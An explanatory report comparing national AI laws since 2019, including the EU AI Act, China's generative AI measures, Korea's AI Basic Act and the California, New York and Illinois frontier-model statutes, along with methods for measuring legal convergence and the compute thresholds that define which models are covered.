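# Where national AI rules agree and where they differ: a comparison of provisions since 2019

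## The AI rules being compared and how they came about

AI regulation consists of the laws, decrees, guidelines and codes through which governments control how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. In 2019 the main international text was a list of non-binding principles. By December 2026 the European Union, China, South Korea and California had binding AI rules in force, and New York and Illinois had enacted theirs. Many of these rules cover the same few subjects: which models to regulate, what developers must publish, whom they must tell when something goes wrong, and which uses to forbid.

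### Provisions, binding law and soft law

A provision is a single rule inside a legal text. The whole text, whether a statute, a decree or a voluntary code, is the instrument. For example, a provision in China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms requires a company whose recommendation service can shape public opinion or mobilise people to file details of its algorithm with the regulator within ten working days of launch. This provision has a duty-bearer (the company), a trigger (launching a service of that kind), a required act (filing) and a deadline. Comparisons of whole instruments lose this detail, so two laws can look alike in a summary even if they have few provisions in common.

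Binding law consists of rules that a court or public authority can enforce. Soft law is everything that creates no enforceable duty by itself, such as guidance, codes and strategies. The two often work together. For example, the EU's 2025 Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. Companies that don't sign the Code must still comply with the Act and prove it some other way.

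Binding rules also differ greatly in their penalties, and only the EU's are large for a developer with billions in revenue. A company that breaks the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models (models able to perform a wide range of tasks) risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's frontier AI law caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation. Korea's AI Basic Act caps fines at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the Korean government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any.

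Two American executive orders are relevant to this comparison. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can impose requirements on companies only through powers that Congress has already granted, and the next president can revoke it without Congress's approval.

### Rules for models and rules for uses

Suppose a software company builds a tool for screening job applicants on top of a large language model. A rule for models applies to the language model's developer because of the kind of model it is or the amount of computing used to build it, even before anyone considers using it for recruitment. A rule for uses applies to the company that sells the screening tool and the employer who runs it because hiring is sensitive, even if the underlying model is small.

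The EU AI Act contains both kinds of rule. The three American state laws compared here consist almost entirely of rules for models. China's measures on generative AI don't fit either kind well, because they apply to services offered to the public. A Chinese company can train a model for its own research without being subject to them, but it takes on duties when it opens the model to users in mainland China.

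### From principles to statutes

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. They call for AI that is transparent, robust and accountable, but they are not legally binding. The leaders of the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them a month later. Lawmakers have since used the OECD's definition of an AI system in several statutes.

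In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the first broad AI statute. Like product-safety law, it sorted uses by risk. It banned a few, imposed duties on the risky ones and placed few requirements on the rest. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, but the European Parliament and the member states added one after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The duties for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed them.

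China moved faster by issuing separate rules for different uses of AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, worked with other ministries on rules for recommendation algorithms (in force March 2022), "deep synthesis", or synthetic media such as deepfakes (January 2023), and generative AI services (August 2023). Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025. All of these rules are binding, but they rank below laws passed by the legislature.

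In the United States, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to make companies report to the government when they trained very large models, meaning those that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but later state laws kept the same threshold.

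Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the European law, it covers both uses and models, and it sets duties for "high-impact" AI, generative AI and the largest models.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and convened a group of experts. A year later he signed a less strict bill, SB 53, which binds developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models trained with the most computing power. It has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it to follow California's law. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

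Illinois came third, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the act as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws, but the first to require independent audits of frontier models. Most of its obligations fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to keep a safety framework and undergo audits start a year later.

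### Why states write the American rules

Congress has passed no general statute on the safety of AI models, and states have passed their own laws instead. Companies cannot easily build a different model for each state, so a few state laws can set terms for the whole country. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called the three state statutes a de facto national compliance standard for this reason, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reached a similar conclusion. That description was slightly premature, because as of December 2026 only California's law is in force, and Illinois requires no audits before 2028.

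California has also taken a leading developer to court. In November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

The federal government could end state regulation of AI through pre-emption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July. That vote overstates opposition to the idea, because Ted Cruz, its chief advocate in the Senate, also voted for removal after a compromise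 collapsed.

The White House then tried to preempt state AI laws without Congress. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Andy Jung (2026) of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, traced the sequence from Trump's declaration in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" to Executive Order 14365 a month later. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. It also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. A president cannot strike down a state statute, so SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks later.

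### Where federal pre-emption stands

Action moved back to Congress in 2026. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). The bill that bears most directly on the state laws began as a draft called the Great American AI Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also covered workforce training and international standards, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identified its rules for frontier models as the part that mattered most to many developers. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced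 AI.

Within weeks the two sponsors had narrowed it and renamed it the FRONTIER Act. PRIA, a service that summarises bills, lists three areas in which states could no longer create new substantive duties for developers: transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party auditing, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their power over those who deploy and use AI, and their rules to protect minors. The division almost exactly matches the one between models and uses, with the federal government taking over regulation of models and leaving much of the regulation of uses to the states. The Act's effect would depend heavily on whether the word "new" spares duties that California, New York and Illinois have already enacted. It would also matter whether a case like Bonta's rested on a general law or on one aimed at developers.

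Some critics of the first draft came to support the narrower revision. One of them, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent auditing of AI, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the revision was the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a tougher bargain. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Industry would get a single set of rules in exchange for safety requirements stronger than any state has written.

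None of these texts had become law by early December 2026. The Congress that produced them ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thought the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Trump keeps his veto, so any such standard will need support from both parties.

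### China's planned AI law

China has many AI rules but no AI statute. The State Council, the country's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it with vaguer wording in 2025. AI legislation appeared again in two plans published on 11 May 2026, both covered in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). In one, the State Council said it would speed up comprehensive legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. In the other, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which would have to pass the law, committed to less. It listed AI only as a preparatory item, which meant that the responsible bodies should research and draft legislation and the committee would schedule a review as circumstances allowed.

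Officials have since mostly repeated the promise rather than added to it. On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, spoke of speeding up the AI law, as reported in TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. On 3 November another official at the agency, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on a "basic and comprehensive" law, together with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. China still had no unified national statute on AI, according to Caixin's report of that briefing, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Three days later the Standing Committee closed a session at which it adopted several laws, including ones on cross-border corruption and Antarctica. Its only AI item was the ratification of a treaty to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

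China's delay in passing a unified AI law is partly deliberate. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told Legal Daily that China makes narrow rules for concrete problems first and will write a unified law when conditions are right. He thinks AI is so varied that an early general statute would be reduced to empty principles. He also expected the existing duties on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment to move into higher-ranking law in time. An English version of the interview, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), places that work within a programme of three to five years. If Zhi is right, much of the content of a future Chinese AI law is already in force in narrower rules.

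### The main instruments in December 2026

| Instrument | Date | Status | Whom it binds | In force, December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019, revised May 2024 | Soft law | Nobody; governments adhere voluntarily | Current, without binding force |
| China: recommendation algorithm rules | March 2022 | Binding ministry-level rules | Providers of recommendation services | Yes |
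| China: deep synthesis rules | January 2023 | Binding ministry-level rules | Mainly providers of synthetic-media services and their technical suppliers | Yes |
| China: generative AI measures | August 2023 | Binding ministry-level rules | Providers of generative AI services to the public | Yes |
| China: labelling measures | September 2025 | Binding ministry-level rules | AI content services and online platforms | Yes |
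| US: Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | Federal agencies and, through them, developers of very large models | No |
| EU AI Act | August 2024 | Binding statute | Mainly providers and deployers, including foreign firms that sell into the EU | In part; high-risk duties postponed |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Soft law | Nobody by itself; model providers may sign | Current, voluntary |
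| Korea: AI Basic Act | Passed December 2024 | Binding statute | Businesses that develop AI or offer products and services using it | Yes, since 22 January 2026; grace period on fines |
| California: SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | Binding statute | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Yes, since 1 January 2026 |
| US: Executive Order 14365 | December 2025 | Binding on the executive branch | Federal agencies | Yes; overrides no state law |
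| New York: RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Binding statute | Large frontier developers | No; from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Binding statute | Frontier developers, mainly those above $500 million in revenue | No; from 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| US: FRONTIER Act | Introduced 2026 | Bill | Would bind frontier developers and limit the states | No |
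| China: comprehensive AI law | In planning | No bill before the legislature | Undecided | No |

### Why the texts might agree

Two of these texts may contain the same rule for several reasons. Legislators may have copied it, as Illinois did from California and New York. Companies may have pressed for uniformity, since one set of duties costs less to meet than three. The drafters may have started from a common template, such as an OECD definition or the computing threshold in Biden's revoked order. Or several governments may have faced the same problem at once and chosen the same answer.

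In a few cases, the dates show that one text was not copied from another. China's generative AI measures took effect in August 2023, four months before EU negotiators agreed their own chapter on general-purpose models, so the Chinese drafters cannot have copied the final European text. Both were responding to ChatGPT. Most cases are harder to settle, because drafts circulate for years before a law passes and officials read one another's. Korean legislators were considering AI bills well before the EU finished its act, but passed their own law only months after it did, which could reflect imitation, independent work, or some of each. The reasons that texts agree, whether copying, pressure, shared templates or similar problems, may well differ from one provision to the next, even within a single statute.

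## How convergence between laws is measured

Legal convergence means that the rules of different jurisdictions grow more alike. Counting the AI laws that each country has passed is the simplest way to look for it, but it works badly because a statute with fines and a policy paper count equally, whatever they require. Some researchers therefore compare laws one provision at a time, although their results depend heavily on the categories they choose.

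### Why counting laws misleads

Governments use the label "AI regulation" for very different things. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a paper that classifies AI laws, contrasts the UK's "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation" with the EU AI Act. The British policy, published in 2023, contains no legally binding requirements, while companies that break the European act face fines. Someone who counts both as AI regulation may overestimate how much the British policy protects people.

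The paper addresses this problem by comparing only binding texts, using eleven metrics that include adoption status, sanctions and enforcement. It covers five early efforts to regulate AI: the EU AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, China's generative AI measures, and bills from Canada and Brazil. Even a careful list of binding texts can include several that are not in force. By July 2026, only the European and Chinese texts were. President Trump had revoked the order, Canada's bill had lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and Brazil's had not passed.

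### How coding works

To code a law, researchers break it into provisions and record the same facts about each one, choosing from a fixed list of permitted answers called a codebook. For example, a 2025 resolution by Brazil's National Council of Justice, which governs the country's courts, includes a provision on reporting incidents. The duty-bearers are courts, the trigger is an adverse event involving generative AI, the deadline is 72 hours, and the consequence of failing to report is an order to put things right. Once two laws are coded, researchers can check whether they agree on each fact separately, such as the deadline or who must report.

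In their August 2026 working paper, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues coded rules on general-purpose AI in this way. The team came mainly from Arcadia Impact, which runs research programmes on AI governance.

The sample consists of twenty "AI middle powers", meaning jurisdictions with some economic or regulatory weight but no company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. France and Canada qualify because, by outside estimates, their leading developers, Mistral and Cohere, have not crossed that threshold. The other members are the EU, Germany, the UK, Switzerland, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India, Australia, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The researchers picked them for regional spread and partly for the languages the team could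 read. Because the sample is not random, its percentages describe only these twenty jurisdictions.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites, using the same search terms everywhere. They put each text through an eight-step scope test. A text could qualify by defining general-purpose AI or a sub-class of it, such as generative AI, or by containing rules that respond to risks specific to general-purpose models. Loss of human control over an AI system and help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons always counted as such risks. Texts other than national strategies also had to direct somebody to do something. The team left out military rules, court judgments and most voluntary pledges by companies.

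The test was fairly strict. The Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI failed it because the treaty addresses AI in general. South Africa had no qualifying text because the government had withdrawn its only candidate, a draft AI policy, in April.

From the texts that passed, the researchers extracted provisions in four areas:

- assessment of systemic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a whole sector or society;
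- evaluation and verification, which covers tests of what a model does and checks on claims about it;
- prohibitions, together with the monitoring needed to notice a breach;
- reporting of serious incidents after they happen.

The team normally made one record for each relevant section of a law and tagged it with every area the section covered. Each record held the exact wording, who bore the duty and the strength of the verb ("must", "should" or "may"). The team coded the legal status of the whole instrument separately, because even a guideline that no court will enforce can contain the word "must". Anthropic's model Claude helped produce 471 of the 587 records, and a researcher checked each of those against the original text.

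The team also recorded a "confirmed absence" when a completed search found no rule in one of the four areas. Ordinary policy trackers leave a blank in such cases, so a reader can't tell whether no rule exists or nobody looked for one. Outside experts then reviewed the findings, in interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and in writing for the other seventeen jurisdictions. A confirmed absence is still weaker evidence than a provision anyone can read, because a better search could find a rule.

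### Agreement on subject, disagreement on force

The search found 101 instruments containing 382 provisions, and it confirmed 205 absences. Only 85 of the provisions (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, together just over half. The UK has 12 and Korea has 8. By the paper's count, ten jurisdictions have none.

Schwab and colleagues concluded that the jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force". By form they mostly mean subject matter. Eleven of the twenty have provisions in all four areas, if EU law is counted for France and Germany. Fifteen or sixteen have provisions in at least three. The paper gives both numbers, possibly because it lists Taiwan as having evaluation rules in one of its tables but as having none in the text. This agreement can rest on a single provision in an area, since only the EU, the UK, Australia, Japan and Brazil have more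 than one in every area.

The provisions differ much more in legal force. Almost half of them, 181 of 382, only recommend an action, and the paper identifies an enforcement route for just 32 of those. Another 94 use the word "must", but most of these are in texts that create no enforceable duty.

Many of the binding rules also impose no duties on providers, the companies that build general-purpose models and put them on the market. The UK has sixteen instruments on general-purpose AI, so it would rank high in a simple count. But its twelve binding provisions all come from two statutes, the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none imposes a duty on these providers. Outside the EU, only Korea has imposed binding duties on them by its own legislation.

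One possible reason is that governments mostly used existing regulators. The researchers identified 144 public bodies with a role in these rules, only 31 of which were set up specifically for AI. A financial supervisor can quickly issue AI rules to the banks it already oversees, but it has no authority over a foreign model developer. The researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and they can't test it with their data.

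### How far to trust the twenty-jurisdiction map

The sample leaves out the United States and China, where companies build the strongest models. Countries without a frontier developer have no domestic company to impose a frontier developer's duties on, so a sample of such countries was likely to contain few of those duties. China's measures on generative AI and the three American state laws are binding statutes or regulations. Adding them could well raise the 22% figure, although nobody has coded them by the same method.

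The categories come partly from the EU AI Act, along with texts from the OECD and the G7, so the Act will naturally contain most of the duties on the list. Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the EU's full coverage. They checked their results by removing twelve instruments that had qualified only by defining a sub-class such as generative AI. The pattern held, but this check addressed a different concern, that the scope test had let in too many texts about using generative tools. A test for European bias would need categories from another tradition, such as China's concern with services that can shape public opinion.

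Legal status is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. None of Japan's five instruments is binding, yet a Japanese expert told the team that those who receive a ministry's guidance understand it to mean "obey". In the UAE, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks its licence, according to an expert reviewer. A country with no binding provisions may therefore still put real pressure on companies, though these individual judgments can't show how common such pressure is.

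The counts depend on how laws are divided and classified. Because one section normally makes one record, a law divided into many short sections produces more provisions than a law with the same duties in a few long ones. The Brazilian court resolution, which appears to supply ten of Brazil's eighteen binding provisions, is classified as binding in the paper's text but as soft law in its list of sources. If it counted as soft law, the combined share of the EU and Brazil would fall from 52% to 45%, and the headline result that they hold more than half would no longer be true. "Binding" is probably the right label, since the council governs the courts.

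The figure of ten jurisdictions without binding rules is also easy to misread, because it includes France and Germany, where the EU AI Act applies directly. It also seems to include the UAE, though a financial free zone in Dubai has binding data-protection rules that cover AI. That leaves seven with no binding law of this kind: Japan, Israel, Switzerland, Kenya, Chile, Nigeria and South Africa.

Outsiders can check only part of this work. The team published its lists of instruments, public bodies and definitions, but shares the individual provision records only on request. One researcher was responsible for each jurisdiction, and the paper gives no rate of agreement between researchers coding the same law. The map can show that rules are alike in July 2026, but a second map from a later date would be needed to show that they are becoming more alike.

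### Two comparisons that include the United States and China

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in November 2026. The report assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether a binding AI law was in force or whether the government had set up an AI safety institute. They grouped the questions under 22 indicators and graded each country on each indicator, from S (highest) through A, B and C to D, but did not rank the countries overall. The report describes an S or an A as "relatively stable arrangements".

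About two-thirds of the countries received one of the top two grades for setting standards, and more than half did for laws, policies and ethical rules. Only about a quarter did for incident reporting, and about a fifth for controls on deployment.

These are shares of countries, so they can't be compared directly with a 22% share of provisions. The two methods could also give very different results for the same country, and thirteen countries are in both samples. The grades for laws measure regulatory activity more than legal force. To get an A, a country needs at least one legal measure from a list and at least one regulatory action on a specific AI product. The list includes bills that have not passed, and the action can be an investigation or a regulatory meeting. A country with a pending bill and one open investigation therefore gets an A, while a country with a comprehensive binding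 AI law gets only a B if its regulators have not yet acted on any product.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, a scoring system designed around eight jurisdictions: China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the United States and the EU. The unit of analysis is a government's "portfolio", meaning all the official texts it has adopted by a fixed date. An evaluator scores each question from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified) and cites the provision that justifies the score. If the evaluator can't answer a question from the available documents, they mark it "not scorable" and leave it out of the average, so a government doesn't lose points because its documents are hard to find.

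The weights strongly affect the total score. The questions fall under 25 criteria in five categories, and by default each category makes up a fifth of the total. Enforceability is one of six equally weighted criteria in its category, so it makes up only a thirtieth of the total. The whole category for socioeconomic impact and innovation counts six times as much. A country with detailed voluntary guidance and well-funded research programmes could therefore outscore one with stricter laws. Prabhakar and colleagues separate detail from legal force and report each category on its own, so readers can see when this has happened.

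The three methods treat even the same kinds of text differently:

| Text | Schwab and colleagues | World Internet Conference | Prabhakar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, a statute with no fines for companies | Not among the binding rules on general-purpose AI | Enough for at least a B on laws | Part of Japan's portfolio, with enforceability scored separately |
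| California's SB 53 | Outside the sample | Can count towards the US grade, with its limited reach noted | Left out unless the evaluator declares a wider scope |
| A bill still before the legislature | Recorded as a non-binding proposal | Enough for at least a B on laws | Left out until adopted |

The results agree on incident reporting, which was a weak area in the 24-country assessment and the area where Schwab and colleagues most often found no rule. Because the two teams used such different categories, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

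### Three levels of agreement

Splitting agreement into three levels removes much of the confusion about convergence. Two provisions have the same subject if they cover the same matter. They have the same design if they also share a trigger, a duty-bearer and a deadline. They have the same force if they are equally binding.

Suppose one country requires AI developers to report any death caused by their models within five days, and fines those that don't. A second country publishes guidance asking hospitals to report AI failures promptly. These two rules share only a subject. If a third country copies the first country's rule into a voluntary code, the two versions have the same subject and design but differ in legal force.

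A shared subject is weak evidence that two laws have a common origin, because many governments would think of incident reporting on their own. Fewer would independently choose the same trigger for a report, the same party to file it and the same deadline. These elements need to be compared separately, since laws often share one and differ on the others.

A rule's force depends on whether it is binding, whether it has taken effect, who can enforce it and what the penalty is. The EU and Korea both have binding duties for developers of very large models, but Korea's rules have much less force because its fines are tiny compared with the EU's.

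In these terms, the twenty jurisdictions agree widely on subject, and much less on design or force.

### Four kinds of evidence that a rule spread

Two rules can agree at every level even if neither government copied the other. To show that a rule spread from one jurisdiction to another, which is called diffusion, a researcher needs evidence about how the text was drafted.

An explicit citation is a passage in a law, or in the official papers behind it, that names a foreign text. It proves that the drafters knew of that text but not that they followed it, because drafters also cite foreign laws to reject them. A missing citation proves very little, since legislators can borrow without saying so. Schwab and colleagues found that 36 of their 101 instruments name another instrument in the set, and eight name the EU AI Act or its amending regulation. Most of the references they found come from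 guidance, codes or strategies that name the statute they were built around, so the totals are a poor measure of borrowing across borders.

Evidence of a link is stronger when laws share wording, especially an unusual phrase, an arbitrary number or a mistake. But shared wording doesn't show who copied whom, or whether both drafters used a common template. Two statutes that share the OECD's definition of an AI system, for instance, may each have taken it directly from the OECD. Translation also makes copying harder to detect, because a Korean law can follow an English text closely without sharing any phrases with it.

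Timing can rule out copying but can't prove it, because a later text may still have been written independently. The date that matters is usually when the first draft became available. For example, a law passed in 2023 could have borrowed from the AI Act because the Commission's proposal was already public. Different parts of a law can also have different dates. A drafter in 2021 could have copied the AI Act's bans but not its chapter on general-purpose models, which was added later.

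The last kind of evidence is a record of who asked for a change, such as consultation responses, lobbying disclosures, successive drafts and letters released under freedom-of-information laws. These records can show that a company or a foreign government made a request and that the text later changed to match it. It is harder to prove that the request caused the change, because others may have asked for the same thing or legislators may already have planned it. The evidence for this is much stronger when an amendment repeats the wording of the request, or when the decision-maker names the law being followed, as when New York agreed to rewrite the RAISE Act to follow California's law. A missing record is weak evidence that nobody asked, since much lobbying happens in private.

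All four kinds of evidence concern legal texts, so they don't capture rules that spread through companies. A company can apply EU requirements to its products worldwide without any other legislature passing a law. Evidence of that has to come from the company's own documents and products.

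## Which models are covered: definitions and compute thresholds

Most governments that regulate AI models describe in words which models their rules cover. A few also set a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York and Korea use 10^26. A model trained with an amount of compute between the two thresholds is therefore in the most heavily regulated class under EU law but in no special class under the other three laws.

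### Five ways to bring a model into scope

Schwab and colleagues, in their map of twenty jurisdictions, distinguished five ways in which a legal text can bring a model into its scope:

- a description in words, such as the EU AI Act's reference to models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks;
- a number, such as an amount of training compute or a count of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model);
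- designation, in which a public authority names a particular model;
- context of use, such as hiring or medicine;
- type of output, such as synthetic images or text.

Korea defines "high-impact AI" by its context of use, regardless of the size of the underlying model. In CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the Korean AI Basic Act, the term covers systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in any of ten listed areas. These include energy supply, medical devices, hiring and loan decisions, and the government can add more by decree. China's generative AI measures use type of output instead. They cover technology that generates text, images, audio or video, and set no compute threshold.

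A compute threshold is easy to apply in advance, because a developer knows roughly how much compute it plans to use. Schwab and colleagues call this kind of trigger "capability-based", which is slightly misleading, since training compute is an input and only a rough indicator of what a model can do. A description leaves more room for dispute but goes out of date more slowly as models grow. Officials can designate a model that the drafters did not foresee, but only after examining it.

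### Fifty-two definitions, two compute triggers

The team found 52 definitions of general-purpose AI, or of a narrower class such as generative AI, in seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions. Peru, South Africa and Switzerland had none. Fifteen of the seventeen rely only on a description, a type of output, or both. The EU and Korea add a compute threshold and a power to designate, and Korea also considers the context of use.

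Schwab and colleagues compared each of the 52 definitions with six features of general-purpose AI: large scale, ability to perform varied tasks, training on vast unlabelled data, use as a foundation for other systems, advanced performance, and potential for high impact. The most common feature, training on unlabelled data, appeared in only 22. Just over two-thirds of the definitions left out the ability to perform varied tasks, which makes a model general-purpose. Eighteen contained none of the six features because they defined generative AI purely by what it produces. The EU's definitions together contain all six.

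Korea's definitions contain four of the features, but not the ability to perform varied tasks. In principle, a very large model built for one purpose, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, could meet Korea's compute condition but fall outside the European and Californian definitions, which both require generality.

Half of the 52 definitions describe a model. Only four describe a system in the EU's sense, meaning a product built on a model. Most of the others use the terms loosely, or refer only to "AI" or "technology". The distinction helps determine whether a duty falls on the model's developer or on a company that built a product with it. The EU is the only one of the twenty to define models and systems separately in binding law.

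Binding instruments, where a definition would have the most legal effect, are also less likely than non-binding texts to define general-purpose AI or something similar. Only five of the twenty binding instruments in the sample do so: the EU AI Act, Korea's act and its enforcement decree, an Australian online safety standard, and the Brazilian court resolution. Nearly half of the non-binding texts include such a definition. Schwab and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between effort and consequence, but some binding laws don't need a definition. For example, a law that bans the creation of sexual images of children by any means doesn't need to define the model used to make them. The absence matters more when a law puts duties on developers, who need to know whether it applies to them before they release a model.

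### The EU's presumption at 10^25

The EU AI Act has two tiers for models. The lower tier covers models that meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. Because that definition is vague, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines add an indicative test of whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text.

The upper tier is for models with systemic risk, whose providers have extra duties on safety and security. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Regulators would find that hard to establish for every new release, so Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

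A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the upper tier, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria include benchmark results, the number of parameters and reach, which is presumed to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

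Companies that modify someone else's model can also be covered. Under the guidelines, a company normally becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is 10^25 FLOP, far more than a business customer would use for ordinary fine-tuning.

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, without a new statute. The Digital Omnibus amended other parts of the Act in 2026, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force in September. Erben and colleagues recommended a higher threshold of 10^26, with periodic reviews, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

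### 10^26 and $500 million in the American states

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, the company is a large frontier developer and has further duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

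California's compute threshold is much more rigid than the EU's. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations is covered even if its developer argues that it is harmless, and the state can't designate a dangerous model trained with less. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but changing them requires legislation.

New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by "distilling" a frontier model, which means training a new model on the larger one's outputs, if the compute for this cost more than $5 million. The later rewrite replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue threshold, which Illinois also uses for most of its duties.

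The two tests favour different companies because training costs rise with the size of the model, while revenue depends on sales. A start-up with billions from investors but no product yet could train one of the world's largest models and still avoid the heavier duties in all three states. The revenue threshold protects small companies and universities, but few of them can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations anyway.

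### Korea's three conditions

Korea's act imposes a safety duty on operators of AI systems above a level of training compute, and leaves the government to fix that level by decree. Under the final decree, which took effect with the act, compute is only one of three conditions. The Seoul law firm that wrote Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026) lists them:

- the system's cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP;
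- it uses cutting-edge AI technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on people's basic rights.

A system must meet all three. English-language summaries written before the final text came out can mislead. In January 2026 Cooley, another law firm, gave only the compute figure, based on the earlier public notice of the decree. A developer that relied on such a summary would think that any system above 10^26 was covered, when it can still argue that its technology isn't cutting-edge or that its effect on rights is small.

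This resembles the EU's rebuttal procedure, but in the EU a model above the compute threshold is in the upper tier until its provider persuades the Commission otherwise, whereas in Korea the duty applies only if the two further conditions are also met. Neither condition has a numerical threshold.

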